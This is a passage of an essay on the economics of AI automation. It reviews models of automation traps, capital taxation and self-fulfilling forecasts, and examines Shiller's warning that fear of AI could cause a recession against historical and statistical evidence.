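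Trammell and Patel answer that people can have power without being needed for production, because power can also come from the ability to cause damage. They worry that AI may spread that ability widely, for example by helping people make biological weapons. They hope society can find safer ways to keep power dispersed, much as people took up exercise when their jobs stopped being physical. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that a virus endangers people far more than it endangers a state that runs on machines, and that a government that feared its citizens would have a reason to control them more tightly. The objection is strong, and it suggests that voters would do better to settle how to share the gains from automation while they still have bargaining power than to count on finding a new source of power later.

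### Whether the owners would keep their wealth

The forecast of a permanent underclass assumes a permanent upper class, but the rich have historically been less secure than that. In the later Roman empire, many free farmers became dependent on large landowners, and emperors passed laws that tied tenants to the land. Yet the senatorial families who gained from this mostly lost power in the western empire to military leaders, many of them Germanic, on whom the old order had relied for protection. Individual families adapted and survived, but they no longer ruled as a class.

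Borretti makes a similar point about the owners of AI in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*. He assumes that AI and robots do all work better and more cheaply than people. The machines would be necessary because they produce everything, and the state because it enforces property rights, but the shareholders would serve no necessary function. In a serious war, a government would want their factories. It could arrest the owners and transfer the shares, and the machines would go back to work the next day. Governments that seize property today frighten off the people who create wealth, but in this scenario production would no longer depend on people. Borretti extends the argument to politicians and generals, who would be too slow to compete with states that let AI decide.

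This is a good argument against buying shares as insurance against falling into the underclass, which some people in the industry are trying to do. But it offers the have-nots little comfort, because a state that could dispossess billionaires so easily would not need anyone else's consent either. It also depends on a government strong enough to ignore the rich before machines make them unnecessary. Krugman's *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026) describes a country moving in the other direction, where billionaires have enormous political influence and pay low effective taxes on capital. He expects this existing inequality to make AI's harms worse.

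### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel mainly propose the same remedy as Piketty, a heavy tax on capital that rises with wealth. Automation makes such a tax easier to defend in one respect. Governments now limit taxes partly to encourage effort, and a fully automated economy would need little human effort.

The tax rate has to rise with wealth because a flat tax would only slow the divergence. If the government spent the proceeds, a 50 percent tax on the two sisters' returns would cut their net return to 5 percent and the ratio of their wealth after 50 years from 7.4 to 2.7. But the ratio would keep growing and reach 20 after 150 years. To stop that growth, the government must tax the richer sister at a higher rate or give capital to people who have less.

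Taxing capital would also slow growth more than it does now. In an economy that grows because machines make more machines, every euro that a tax diverts from investment to spending reduces growth. Trammell and Patel think the slower growth is worth accepting for anyone who wants to limit inequality. They would tax large inheritances most heavily and subsidise small ones. They cite an estimate that around half of the money people leave behind was not saved for heirs but was left unspent when they died, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing the living would.

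The hardest problem with taxing capital is that owners can invest it elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries with the same tax rate, and one raises its rate. She leaves her existing factories where they are but puts all her new investment in the other country. The low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital after about eight years if her return is 5 percent, and in less than a year if it is 100 percent. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere, since they would not need a skilled local workforce. In 2010 the United States forced Swiss banks to report on American customers by threatening them with a 30 percent tax on payments from the US. Such threats work against a small country, but a tax haven full of robot factories might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

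Land cannot be moved to avoid a tax, and taxing it does not reduce the supply. However, a land tax can raise no more than the land earns, and all natural resources together account for about 5 percent of income. Trammell and Patel also consider forcing the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must, and making it easier for small savers to invest in private firms.

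City Journal objects to paying people from AI taxes on the grounds that welfare encourages them to give up work. That is a reasonable objection while there are jobs worth taking, but it would not be in the economy that Trammell and Patel describe. Governments, however, will have to choose their policies before they know which economy they are in.

Neiman's proposals suit that uncertainty better. He would stop firms from deducting both the full cost of a machine and all the interest on the loan used to buy it, and would tax investment gains that now escape tax when an owner dies. He would also make the safety net grow as labour's share of income falls, and have the government open an investment account for every child, with the largest deposits for the poorest. If Trammell and Patel are right, these accounts would give the have-nots some capital before wages disappeared. If they are wrong,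 the children would still have some savings. The deposits would have to be large, though, because $1,000 deposited at birth and left to earn 10 percent a year grows to only about $6,000 by age 18.

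## When a forecast can cause the outcome it predicts

Firms, like governments, have to plan before they know how much work AI will take over. Some may automate because they expect everyone else to, so a forecast of mass automation could help bring it about. But believing a forecast is not always enough to make it come true, since a farmer who expects a drought cannot cause one. The depositors in Merton's story could ruin their bank only because each one's best choice depended on what the others did. A depositor had reason to rush to withdraw money only if they expected others to do the same.

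Economists call an outcome an equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Merton's bank has two equilibria, one in which depositors leave their money in the bank and one in which they run to withdraw it. When there is more than one equilibrium, people's beliefs can determine which one occurs, so a forecast that changes those beliefs can change the outcome. A forecast cannot do this if there is only one equilibrium.

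### Two games between employers

Suppose two firms in one town each decide whether to keep their workers or replace them with AI. The workers shop at both firms, so one firm's layoffs reduce the other's sales. The table gives a firm's profit, in millions of dollars, in two versions of this game.

| Game | This firm's choice | Other firm keeps its workers | Other firm automates |
|---|---|---|---|
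| Coordination game | Keep workers | 10 | 6 |
| Coordination game | Automate | 8 | 7 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Keep workers | 10 | 5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Automate | 12 | 7 |

In the coordination game, a firm that expects the other to keep its workers should do the same, because it earns 10 by keeping them and 8 by automating. A firm that expects the other to automate should automate too, because it earns 7 by automating and 6 by keeping its workers. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the firms end up in the one they expect. Each firm earns 3 more when both keep their workers than when both automate, but once both have automated, neither can reach the better outcome alone.

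A forecast has to be convincing to change what a firm does in this example. If a firm thinks the other will automate with probability *p*, keeping its workers pays 10 − 4*p* on average and automating pays 8 − *p*, so automating is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A firm could read an alarming forecast, raise its estimate of *p* from 20 to 50 percent, and still keep its workers. To change its decision, the firm must also believe that the other firm will act on the forecast, which is a stronger condition than finding the forecast plausible.

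In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm earns more by automating whatever the other firm does: 12 instead of 10 if the other keeps its workers, and 7 instead of 5 if the other automates. The only equilibrium is for both to automate and earn 7 each, although each would earn 10 if both kept their workers. A forecast that both will automate is correct but doesn't cause the outcome, because the firms would automate even if they never heard it.

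The two games also need different remedies. In the coordination game, a believable promise is enough, because a firm that expects the other to keep its workers wants to keep its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm would gain by breaking the promise. A government could charge firms more than $2 million for automating, which would make keeping workers the better choice whatever the other firm does, but the charge would have to be permanent.

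### The reverse big push

Development economists have long argued that a poor country may need a "big push", in which many factories open at once, because each factory needs the others' workers as customers. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, describe the opposite process, in which firms that replace their staff with AI destroy one another's markets. The economy they describe works like the coordination game.

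The model covers a region such as a city, with firms like law offices, design studios and accountants. Every firm already uses AI, which it rents from a supplier elsewhere. It can keep a full team of specialists who work with the AI, or let the AI take over part of the team's work. A team is a fixed cost, because the firm pays salaries in slow months as well as busy ones, whereas it pays for AI by the job. But a team does better work, so the firm can charge more and has more left from each dollar of sales after paying for AI. Keeping the full team is worthwhile if

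extra margin per dollar × sales > payroll that automation would save

A busy firm is therefore more likely to keep its team than a quiet one. How busy a firm is depends on the other firms, because their staff are its customers. Banerjee and Wang calculate each firm's sales, M, as

M = [M₀ + μ(1 − θ)W] ÷ [1 − μθb]

Here M₀ is spending by clients outside the region, W is the average firm's wage bill, and μ is the share of income that residents spend on local services. Residents own a share θ of the firms, and b is the average share of each sales dollar that firms have left after paying for AI. If all the owners live elsewhere, θ is 0 and the equation becomes M = M₀ + μW. Layoffs then reduce W, which lowers every firm's sales.

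An invented town shows how this can produce two outcomes. Suppose a full team costs a firm $1 million a year and AI can replace 56 percent of it. After paying for AI, a firm with a full team has 90 cents left from each sales dollar, and an automated firm has 60 cents. Outside clients spend $1.5 million a year at each firm, residents spend half their income on local services, and the owners live elsewhere.

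| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per firm | $2,000,000 | $1,720,000 |
| Profit if this firm keeps its team | $800,000 | $548,000 |
| Profit if this firm automates | $760,000 | $592,000 |

The profits follow the same pattern as in the coordination game. In the automated town, every firm earns $208,000 less than it would if all had kept their teams, but a firm that rebuilt its team alone would lose another $44,000 a year. Banerjee and Wang prove that whenever both outcomes are possible, every firm earns more in the one with full teams.

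Both outcomes are possible only if the payroll saving is too small to justify automating in the larger market but large enough to justify it in the smaller one. In this town, that requires AI to be able to replace between 52 and 60 percent of the payroll. Below 52 percent, a firm would keep its team even if all the others automated, and above 60 percent it would automate even if all the others kept theirs. Beliefs matter only within this band, which covers 13 percent of the range from zero to its upper limit. If the extra margin were 10 cents instead of 30, the band would cover about 5 percent.

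### Who owns the firms and where the fees go

Banerjee and Wang find that local ownership can make the trap more likely, even though it returns money saved on wages to residents as profit. If residents owned every firm in the town, and sales with full teams were still $2 million, the band would widen to 47 to 60 percent. Residents would spend some of the saved wages as dividends, but an automated firm sends 40 cents of each sales dollar to the AI supplier, while a firm with a full team sends 10. The loss to the town also multiplies, because each dollar that stays there becomes income for someone who spends part of it locally.

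When the firms' owners are local, the result depends on AI fees leaving the region. If the AI supplier's staff and owners also lived in the town and spent their money like everyone else, every dollar of sales would become a resident's income whether people or AI did the work, and automation would not reduce sales. The model therefore fits Portugal or a mid-sized American city better than the United States as a whole, where much of the money spent on AI stays in the country. A whole country could still fall into the trap if AI owners saved most of what they earned, but its central bank could cut interest rates in response, which a city cannot do.

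The result also assumes that laid-off specialists do not quickly find work at comparable pay and that wages do not fall far. In the invented town with outside owners, the automated outcome disappears if laid-off specialists replace a little over half of their lost earnings and keep spending locally. It also disappears if layoffs push wages down by more than about 9 percent, because a firm could then afford to rebuild its team alone. Wages might well fall further than that in a town where more than half the specialists had been laid off. Banerjee and Wang accept that flexible wages narrow the band but show that the trap survives if wages respond only weakly to layoffs.

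In the automated town, firms cut staff because sales are weak. Elsewhere, firms may automate because AI is better for their business. Banerjee and Wang show that layoffs at these firms can reduce local spending enough that other firms automate defensively, so a region could enter the trap without any pessimistic forecast.

### Where expectations decide, and what a government could do

In the model, each firm can reorganise only at random intervals, so it has to guess what the local market will be like for years ahead. Suppose firms in the invented town reorganise every five years on average, switching costs nothing, and they discount future profits at 5 percent a year. If between 14 and 94 percent of firms have full teams today, the town can either recover or decline. If firms expect a recovery, they rebuild their teams and sales rise, and if they expect decline, they automate and sales fall.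 Their expectations prove correct in both cases. This meets Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy, because only the firms' beliefs differ between the two cases.

Banerjee and Wang also study a version in which random shocks keep changing how profitable teams are. Almost every sequence of shocks leads to only one path, so firms are no longer free to choose which forecast to believe. If firms can reorganise very often, they settle on automation whenever keeping a full team is profitable only if more than half of firms do so. In the town, that threshold is 52 percent, so its firms would automate even though they would all earn more with full teams. Because facts determine beliefs in this version, a forecaster has little influence.

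Banerjee and Wang calculate when it is worth paying to rebuild teams that are gone. A planner acting for the region's workers and firm owners should rebuild at every opportunity if enough teams survive, and let automation replace the rest if too few do. Between those levels, the planner should leave things as they are if switching is expensive. In the invented town, rebuilding from nothing would be worth up to about $4 million per firm, or four years of a team's pay, but any firm that did it alone would lose money.

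To get firms to rebuild, Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms with full teams. If half the town's firms were automated and half had full teams, each automated firm would pay $105,000 a year and each firm with a full team would receive that amount. The government would spend nothing, and the payments would stop automatically once every firm had a full team. Similarly, car makers that sell too few electric cars in California or China already have to buy credits from those that sell more. Tesla earned $6.5 billion from such credits between 2023 and 2025. Even with these payments, firms might still expect decline and automate, so the government might also need to persuade them to expect a recovery.

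### The AI layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the same loss of customers, but its model works like the prisoner's dilemma. Identical firms in one industry each decide what share of their tasks to hand from workers to AI. Suppose a worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so automating a task saves $70. Laid-off workers replace 30 percent of their lost pay, which leaves them $70 poorer per task, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore costs the industry $35 in sales. If seven firms share the market equally, the firm that automated the task loses $5 of those sales and its rivals together lose $30. Economists call this a demand externality, because a firm that cuts its workers' income also reduces other firms' sales.

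Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and connecting each further task to AI costs more than the last. A firm stops when that cost reaches $65, the $70 saving minus its own $5 of lost sales. If the seven firms decided together, they would stop at $35. Acting separately, they automate nearly twice as many tasks as would maximize their own profits, and workers lose as well.

The more competitors there are, the smaller the share of the lost sales each firm bears when it automates. Firms automate only if their number exceeds a threshold, which is the lost sales per task divided by the saving per task. Here it is 35 ÷ 70, or 0.5, so any number of firms will automate. Suppose instead that AI costs $60 per task, workers spend all their pay on the industry's products, and laid-off workers find no other income. Each automated task then saves $40 and costs the industry $100 in sales, so the threshold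 is 2.5. Two firms would keep all their workers, because each would lose $50 in sales to save $40. With three firms, each would lose only $33, so they would automate. Cheaper AI lowers the threshold, so the trap can arise with fewer competitors.

In the model, a firm's expectations about its rivals do not affect how much it automates. Rivals' layoffs reduce its sales by an amount it cannot control, so its best choice is the same whether it expects them to automate everything or nothing. Every firm can foresee the damage, but they all automate too much anyway. A public warning would not help unless it led to a law.

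This model differs from Banerjee and Wang's in what a worker is worth to the firm. In *The Reverse Big Push*, a team improves the margin on every sale, so it is worth more when the firm sells more. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, automating a task saves the same $70 however much the firm sells. Firms lose profits in both models, so we could not tell from falling profits during mass layoffs which one is right. We would need to know whether a firm gains by automating while its rivals keep their staff.

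Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies. The table applies their formulas to the seven firms above. Each figure shows how high the cost of connecting a task to AI must be for firms to stop automating.

| Policy | Firms stop at | Best for the firms together |
|---|---|---|
| None | $65 | $35 |
| Universal basic income | $65 | $35 |
| Tax on profits | $65 | $35 |
| Giving workers all the profits | $61 | $35 |
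| Retraining that raises replaced income from 30 to 65 percent | $67.50 | $52.50 |
| Agreement among four of the seven firms | $50 for members, $65 for the others | $35 |
| Tax of $30 per automated task | $35 | $35 |

A basic income adds the same amount to sales however much a firm automates, and a tax on profits takes the same share whatever the firm decides, so neither changes how much automation is most profitable. Retraining reduces the damage from each layoff, and if displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. An agreement among firms fails because each member gains by breaking it. Only the tax on automated tasks makes each firm pay for the $30 of sales it takes from its rivals. That tax has to stay in force as long as laid-off workers are losing income, unlike the payments that Banerjee and Wang propose.

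Better AI makes the problem worse in this model. If AI also produces more per task than a worker, each firm automates further to take customers from its rivals, but none gains any because they all do the same. Falling wages can delay automation, but once it starts, firms still automate too much.

The basic model's weakest assumption is that firm owners spend nothing on the industry's products. If there were no integration costs and owners spent half their profits there, as workers do with their wages, the sector's sales would not fall. With rising integration costs, firms would still automate too much, stopping at about $61, because the last tasks they automate bring in little extra profit for owners to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many industries would show a larger problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all of them. But profits spent on data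 centres or other goods also create sales somewhere. Their measure of welfare counts dollars, so it omits some of the benefit of cheaper products. They present the trap as a weakness in the economy that rapid displacement of workers could expose, and say that layoffs have not yet reached the scale needed to do that.

### How fast firms and workers can move

*History vs. Expectations* (Krugman, 1989 working paper, published 1991) examines when the past determines which of two stable outcomes occurs and when beliefs do. Workers in the model choose between two industries, one of which becomes more productive as more people join it, and everyone could end up in either. If moving were free, workers would all go wherever they expected the others to go, regardless of the starting point. If people move slowly, wages stay close to current levels for a long time whatever anyone expects, so workers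 choose the industry that pays more today and the starting point determines the outcome.

Expectations can decide the outcome, for at least some starting points, only if

r² < 4βγ

where r is the interest rate, β is how strongly pay in the growing industry rises as more people join it, and γ is how quickly workers move. A high interest rate makes people care less about the future, and so less about what others will do. With r at 10 percent and β at 1, γ has to be above 0.0025. If r doubles, γ has to be four times as high.

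In the invented town, too, the range in which expectations determine the outcome would shrink if firms reorganised less often. If they did so every twenty years on average instead of every five, it would go from 14–94 percent of firms with full teams to 29–79 percent. Switching costs also narrow this range. With five years between reorganisations, it disappears if automating once and rebuilding once cost more than about $750,000 in total, or nine months of a full team's pay.

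AI probably lets firms replace teams much faster than they can rebuild them. A firm can rent AI agents within weeks, but it may need years to recruit and train a team. A forecast of automation may therefore be easier to fulfil than to reverse, because once teams have gone, the high cost of rebuilding them makes the outcome depend more on history. History also determines the outcome in the later version of Afrouzi and colleagues' learning model.

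Krugman's model does not predict which beliefs people will hold. When expectations determine the outcome, workers in the model can even move back and forth between industries only because each expects the others to. A model like this can show that a forecast could affect the outcome, but we need evidence about real people to know whether it does.

### Optimism that leaves capital behind

Mistaken beliefs can also have lasting effects. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) describes how excessive optimism about AI could leave an economy with permanently more capital, even after share prices fall.

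In his model, AI capital does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital. As owners grow richer they save a larger share of their income and accept a lower return. The economy is stable when what a unit of capital earns equals what its owners require:

d(K) = q[δ + ρ ÷ (1 + θqK)]

Here d(K) is the yearly income from a unit of capital when the economy has K units, q is the price of a unit, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Owners would require a return of ρ if wealth did not affect their saving, and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 6 percent and θqK is 1, owners accept a return of 3 percent.

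Usually d(K) falls as capital accumulates, because each new machine has fewer workers to operate it. AI keeps d(K) level for a while by supplying the extra labour, but the return owners require keeps falling. The equation can therefore hold at three levels of capital. The economy can settle at the lowest or the highest, and the middle one is a threshold between them. If θ were 0, the required return would not fall and the equation would normally hold at only one level, so the result depends on rich people saving more.

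An economy that starts at the lowest level stays there if investors value capital correctly. If they overestimate the return on AI, share prices rise, companies invest more, and capital accumulates. Disappointing results correct the error more and more slowly, so an overestimate that halves in five years takes another ten to halve again. If capital passes the threshold before the optimism fades too far, the economy continues to the highest level by itself. Otherwise, prices crash and the economy gradually returns to the lowest level as the extra capital wears out. If investors learn fast enough, no amount of initial optimism will get the economy past the threshold.

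The extra return that investors expected never arrives, so this is not quite a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense. Their mistake still changes the economy, and much of the harm falls on them, because they consume less while they finance the boom and then lose money when prices fall.

Workers do better than investors in one respect, because their wages never fall below the starting level, even if the boom fails. If it succeeds, their wages rise but their share of income falls, so the ownership divide widens while workers become better off. These results depend on assumptions that favour workers. The model assumes that ordinary equipment grows in step with AI labour, so AI never leaves people with less equipment to work with. It also assumes that everyone has a job and that firms sell everything they produce, so firms cannot lose customers as they do in the other two AI models.

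Caballero's figures are illustrative, so they do not show how close the present boom is to the threshold. In his model, if a warning ended the optimism before the threshold, wages would eventually fall back to where they started. A warning after the threshold would cost investors money but leave workers with the higher wages.

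## Shiller's warning and the record of past fears about machines

While Caballero writes about investors who are too hopeful, Robert Shiller, a retired Yale economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, worries about workers who are too frightened. The New York Times published his essay "This Doommaxxing Has Got to Stop" on 22 June 2026. "Doommaxxing" is internet slang for taking gloom as far as it will go. The Salt Lake Tribune published the full text two days later as *We have to stop freaking out about A.I* (2026). Shiller accepts that AI could lower employment, but he worries less about the technology than about the fear it creates.

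### How a story could cost jobs

Shiller argues that people become more careful when they hear, often from the leaders of AI companies, that machines will take their jobs. They put off buying a house, choose a cheaper school for their children, or decide not to have children at all. Any one of these decisions may be sensible, but when millions of households make them together, builders and shops lose customers and lay off staff. The layoffs then seem to be caused by machines, which makes the prediction more convincing.

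Fear would have to spread widely to do this much damage. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, at around $50,000 each. If fear made one buyer in ten wait a year, sales would fall by about $80 billion, or a quarter of one percent of the American economy. Causing a recession would take a broader drop in spending, or a second round in which laid-off car workers cut their own spending.

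The last step, in which people blame the machines, comes from Shiller's book *Narrative Economics*. The book describes economic stories as spreading from person to person, much like diseases, and changing what people buy and how firms hire. In a passage quoted in Prof G Media's *Apocalypse No*, Shiller writes that people mistake the hardship of a temporary recession for "the job-destroying effects of the machines", and that their pessimism then makes the recession worse.

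This is an unusual self-fulfilling prophecy because the jobs disappear as forecast even if no machine does any of the work. It still meets Biggs's condition that the people involved misread what happened. A past recession supports Shiller only if people feared machines before it began or while it was getting worse, and spent less because of that fear.

Shiller offers little evidence that this is happening now. He refers to reports that fear of AI is worsening a hiring freeze and contributing to record lows in consumer sentiment, but does not describe them. Roytburg (2026), in *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling prophesy*, reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, has found no significant change in the mix of occupations most exposed to AI since ChatGPT appeared. That fits Shiller's view that fears about AI exceed its effects so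 far, though entry-level hiring in exposed occupations has fallen. Neither finding shows whether the fear itself has reduced employment.

### The Luddites and the "automation recession"

Shiller traces the idea of machines replacing workers back to Aristotle, who imagined a loom and a lyre that could work by themselves, making servants unnecessary. His first example involving real machines is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century. Roytburg dates their revolt to the 1830s, but the attacks began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and had mostly ended by 1817. The later date may come from confusion with the Swing riots of 1830, when farm labourers in southern England broke threshing machines.

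The Luddites fit one part of Shiller's argument, because they may have blamed machines for hardship that also came from expensive food and the disruption of trade by war with France. But they responded by breaking the machines, and nobody has shown that they caused a slump by spending less. Their fear was also partly correct. Over the following decades, power looms destroyed the handloom weavers' trade and their pay collapsed. Roytburg summarizes Shiller as saying that fear ran ahead of displacement each time, but this is true of the weavers only in the sense that the fear came first.

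The recession of 1957 and 1958 is a better example of people mistakenly blaming machines for job losses. Journalists noticed that manufacturers were ordering less equipment while interest in automated equipment was growing, and they called the downturn the "Automation Recession". The fall in orders was weak evidence for this, because firms that were rapidly replacing workers with machines would normally order more equipment. Later writers mostly described an ordinary cyclical downturn. The usual explanation is that the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates to hold down inflation, and firms then cut investment and ran down their stocks of goods. The name "Automation Recession" does not show that fear of automation made anyone spend less.

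The years after that recession are a problem for Shiller's argument, because a boom followed even though the fear of machines was still strong enough in 1964 to produce the Triple Revolution letter. A large tax cut that year, and then military spending on the war in Vietnam, gave people and firms more money to spend, and under those policies the fear was not enough to cause a slump.

Prof G Media reports that in *Narrative Economics* Shiller also blames fear of computers for worsening the recessions of the early 1980s. That effect seems hard to isolate, because the Federal Reserve had raised its main interest rate to nearly 20 percent to stop inflation, which would have caused a severe recession whatever people thought about computers.

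### What cut spending in the 1930s

The Great Depression is Shiller's most important case. Along with fear, he lists bank failures, a weak response by the Federal Reserve and punishing tariffs among its causes, but he thinks economists have paid too little attention to the stories people told one another. Some were about ruined investors killing themselves and men in business suits selling apples in the street. Others were about machines, such as the dial telephones that would replace operators.

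Charlie Chaplin's *Modern Times*, one of Shiller's examples, came out in 1936, three years after the economy reached its lowest point, so it cannot have helped cause the collapse. Talk of "technological unemployment" is a better candidate because it sprang up just before the Depression. Shiller compared today's concerns about AI with that story in an earlier interview with Business Insider. But if stories did deepen the slump, the ones about suicides and apple sellers could have done so without the ones about machines.

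Shiller relies on the economist Christina Romer for the effect of fear on spending. He cites her for the view that the stock market crash of 1929 did not cause the Depression. Only about 2 percent of American households owned shares, he writes, and the decisive damage came from a collapse in consumer spending, which she attributed to sudden uncertainty about future incomes. *The Economic Impact*, a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, gives some support to the view that the crash was not the cause, since it dismisses lost dividends as a reason for the fall in spending. But Shiller omits Romer's argument, in *The Great Crash and the Onset of the Great Depression* (1990), that the crash created the uncertainty and mattered because it frightened people who owned no shares.

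Uncertainty can stop a family from buying something even if they expect to be fine. Suppose that in November 1929 a family can buy a car now or wait until spring. Having the car over the winter is worth $20 to them, but if they buy it and the father then loses his job, they will have to sell it at a loss of $200. Buying now makes sense only if the chance of him losing his job is below 10 percent. If that chance rises from 5 to 15 percent, he will still probably keep his job, but the family will put off buying the car, though not food.

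Romer found that spending on durable goods, such as cars and furniture, fell drastically in late 1929, while spending on perishable goods rose slightly. Families that had simply become poorer would be unlikely to have bought more food. She also found that professional forecasters became less sure of their predictions after the crash, and that stock market volatility had been associated with lower production of durable goods in earlier years too.

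This is good evidence that uncertainty about income can reduce spending enough to matter. However, the uncertainty came from share prices, not stories about machines, and it was temporary. The working-paper version, *The Great Crash and the Onset of the Great Depression*, says that consumers held back on spending in late 1929 and for much of 1930. The economy kept shrinking until 1933.

The best-known explanation for those later years is monetary. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in 1963 that the Federal Reserve turned a recession into a depression by letting the money supply shrink as banks failed. Critics objected that scarce money should have raised interest rates, which fell in the early 1930s. But the real cost of borrowing also depends on how people expect prices to change. If a bank charges 3 percent interest and prices are falling by 10 percent a year, the borrower repays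 in dollars that buy more, and the real cost of the loan is about 13 percent.

That answer works only if people expected prices to fall because of monetary policy. Romer and Romer (2013), in *The Missing Transmission Mechanism in the Monetary Explanation of the Great Depression*, tested this by studying Business Week's coverage at the time. They found that monetary contraction and Federal Reserve policy contributed to expectations of falling prices in the middle years of the slump. So Christina Romer, whose work Shiller mainly relies on, has linked the later stage of the Depression to the central bank. Beliefs still matter in this account, but they changed in response to monetary policy.

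Not everyone accepts the monetary explanation either. *Re-examining the Contributions of Money and Banking Shocks*, by the economists Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian, compares the Depression with the slump of 1920 to 1922, when prices fell almost as far:

| Year | Prices | Output | Consumer spending | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 (1920 = 100) | 80.6 | 96.2 | 102.7 | 114.4 |
| 1932 (1929 = 100) | 79.5 | 64.0 | 74.3 | 26.7 |

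Falling prices accompanied a mild slump in one case and a catastrophe in the other. Cole and Ohanian conclude that neither bank failures nor wages that were too high for the new price level can account for the difference, and they discuss falling asset prices and productivity as other possible causes. Shiller could argue that stories explain part of the difference, but the limits of other explanations are not evidence for his. The studies that do find that beliefs played a role trace those beliefs to the crash and to the central bank.

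### Roosevelt on the radio

Shiller hopes that good leadership can counter bad stories. He cites Pedemonte's *Fireside Chats* (2020), which tested whether people who could hear President Franklin Roosevelt's radio "fireside chat" of 28 April 1935 spent more.

Nobody recorded how many people listened in each city, so Pedemonte used the share of households that owned a radio in the 1930 census, five years before the speech. He measured spending in 271 cities by weekly bank debits, the money leaving bank accounts, which rose and fell with department store sales. He then checked whether debits rose more between the month before the speech and the month after it in cities where more households owned radios, mainly comparing cities in the same state.

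Debits rose more after the speech in cities where more households had radios. In the average city, 39 percent of households had one. In a city with about 54 percent, debits rose roughly 3 percent more than in the average city, which Pedemonte estimates as about 2 percent more spending in shops. The difference disappeared after about six months. The speech may have brought purchases forward, or people elsewhere may have caught up as they learned about the new policies.

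Radio owners were richer than other people, so Pedemonte checked whether wealth explained his result. Cities with more homeowners showed no significant extra spending, and allowing for home ownership hardly changed the result for radios. Forests block radio signals, so fewer people bought radios in heavily wooded areas. When Pedemonte used only the differences in ownership that woodland could explain, he found a larger but less precise effect. The published version (Pedemonte, 2024) reaches the same main conclusion.

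Shiller presents this as a success for confident leadership, but Roosevelt's confidence alone doesn't explain it. Roosevelt also gave two fireside chats in 1934, mostly to answer critics, and Pedemonte found no effect from either. In April 1935 he talked about public jobs for the unemployed and the Social Security Act, which would introduce unemployment insurance and old-age pensions. His party had large majorities in Congress, so listeners had good reason to expect the act to pass. People who expect help if they lose their jobs need to save less as a precaution, and bank deposits did fall in states with more radios, though those states may already have been following a different trend.

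Another possible explanation is that some people bought durable goods before the payroll tax for the new programmes took effect. Bank debits dropped in January 1937, when the tax began, and there is some evidence that they dropped more in the cities that had responded most to the speech. Pedemonte thinks that confidence and information about the policy probably both played a part.

The study still supports a premise of Shiller's argument, that public communication can change what ordinary people spend within weeks. But it measures the effect of good news rather than frightening stories, and comparing cities cannot show how much spending rose nationwide. If Pedemonte is right that the content mattered, a credible promise to insure workers against losing their jobs to AI would help more than a change of tone.

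Shiller has little faith in Washington, so he asks Silicon Valley's leaders to stop promoting negative stories. He reminds them that making a model sound dangerous may help to sell it, but that selling anything is harder in a recession. In *The EmpAIre Strikes Back*, the columnist Edroso discusses Shiller's essay alongside other possible motives for the gloomy talk, such as impressing investors before a share sale or attracting engineers who enjoy the drama. If these motives are real, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets the full benefit of its own alarming publicity but suffers only a small part of the damage from a recession, so an appeal to their shared interest is unlikely to change much.

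The uncertainty would remain even if executives said nothing. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, three weeks after Shiller's essay, hundreds of economists admitted they could see little of AI's effects on the economy. On Romer's account, such uncertainty may be enough to make a family put off buying a car, even if nobody predicts disaster.

### Whether moods move the economy

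Shiller has only a few historical cases, each with several possible causes. Economists have also studied the question with data on ordinary booms and slumps. They have long known that consumer confidence tends to fall before spending does. Pessimism may make people spend less, or people may notice early that bad times are coming. John Maynard Keynes called the first kind of force "animal spirits", meaning optimism or pessimism that the facts do not justify.

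Barsky and Sims (2012), in *Information, Animal Spirits, and the Meaning of Innovations in Consumer Confidence*, tried to separate the effects of mood from those of real news. They used a question from the University of Michigan's survey of American consumers, which asks whether the next five years will bring mostly good times or widespread unemployment and depression. If moods drive spending, then spending should jump when confidence rises unexpectedly and fall back once people see their mistake. If confidence reflects real news, spending should rise slowly and stay higher.

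The data from 1960 to 2008 seem to fit the news explanation. After an unexpected rise in confidence, spending and output barely moved at first but then climbed for years. A typical rise predicted that both would be about 0.6 percent higher ten years later. Barsky and Sims then fitted a model of the economy that allowed for both news and animal spirits. Animal spirits and measurement error together explained about half of the unexpected movement in confidence, but almost none of its connection with later spending and output.

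Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *News or Animal Spirits?*, repeated the exercise with data up to 2019, which include the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. Animal spirits explained 21 percent of the unexpected variation in consumer spending in the first quarter, up from 8 percent in the original period. But that share fell to 5 percent after a year and about 1 percent after two, and animal spirits explained almost none of the variation in output. Choi and colleagues also compared American states, using what people in each state thought about the national economy, and again found that spending responded slowly and persistently to confidence.

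This is the strongest general evidence against Shiller, but the method could miss what he fears. Barsky and Sims assume that moods have only temporary effects and treat lasting changes as signs of news. They leave out models with self-fulfilling expectations. If fear permanently pushed a place like Banerjee and Wang's region into the outcome with fewer jobs, confidence would fall first and activity would stay low afterwards, which is the pattern Barsky and Sims attribute to news. They also define news as information about productivity. People who fear AI often expect productivity to rise and their own pay to fall, a combination their model does not separate out.

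Other researchers do find that mood itself affects the economy. Brianti and Cormun (2022) report that when sentiment improves for no real reason, output rises at first and later falls well below its trend. If pessimism works the same way in reverse, a slump caused by fear should be followed by a rebound, as people buy the cars they had put off buying.

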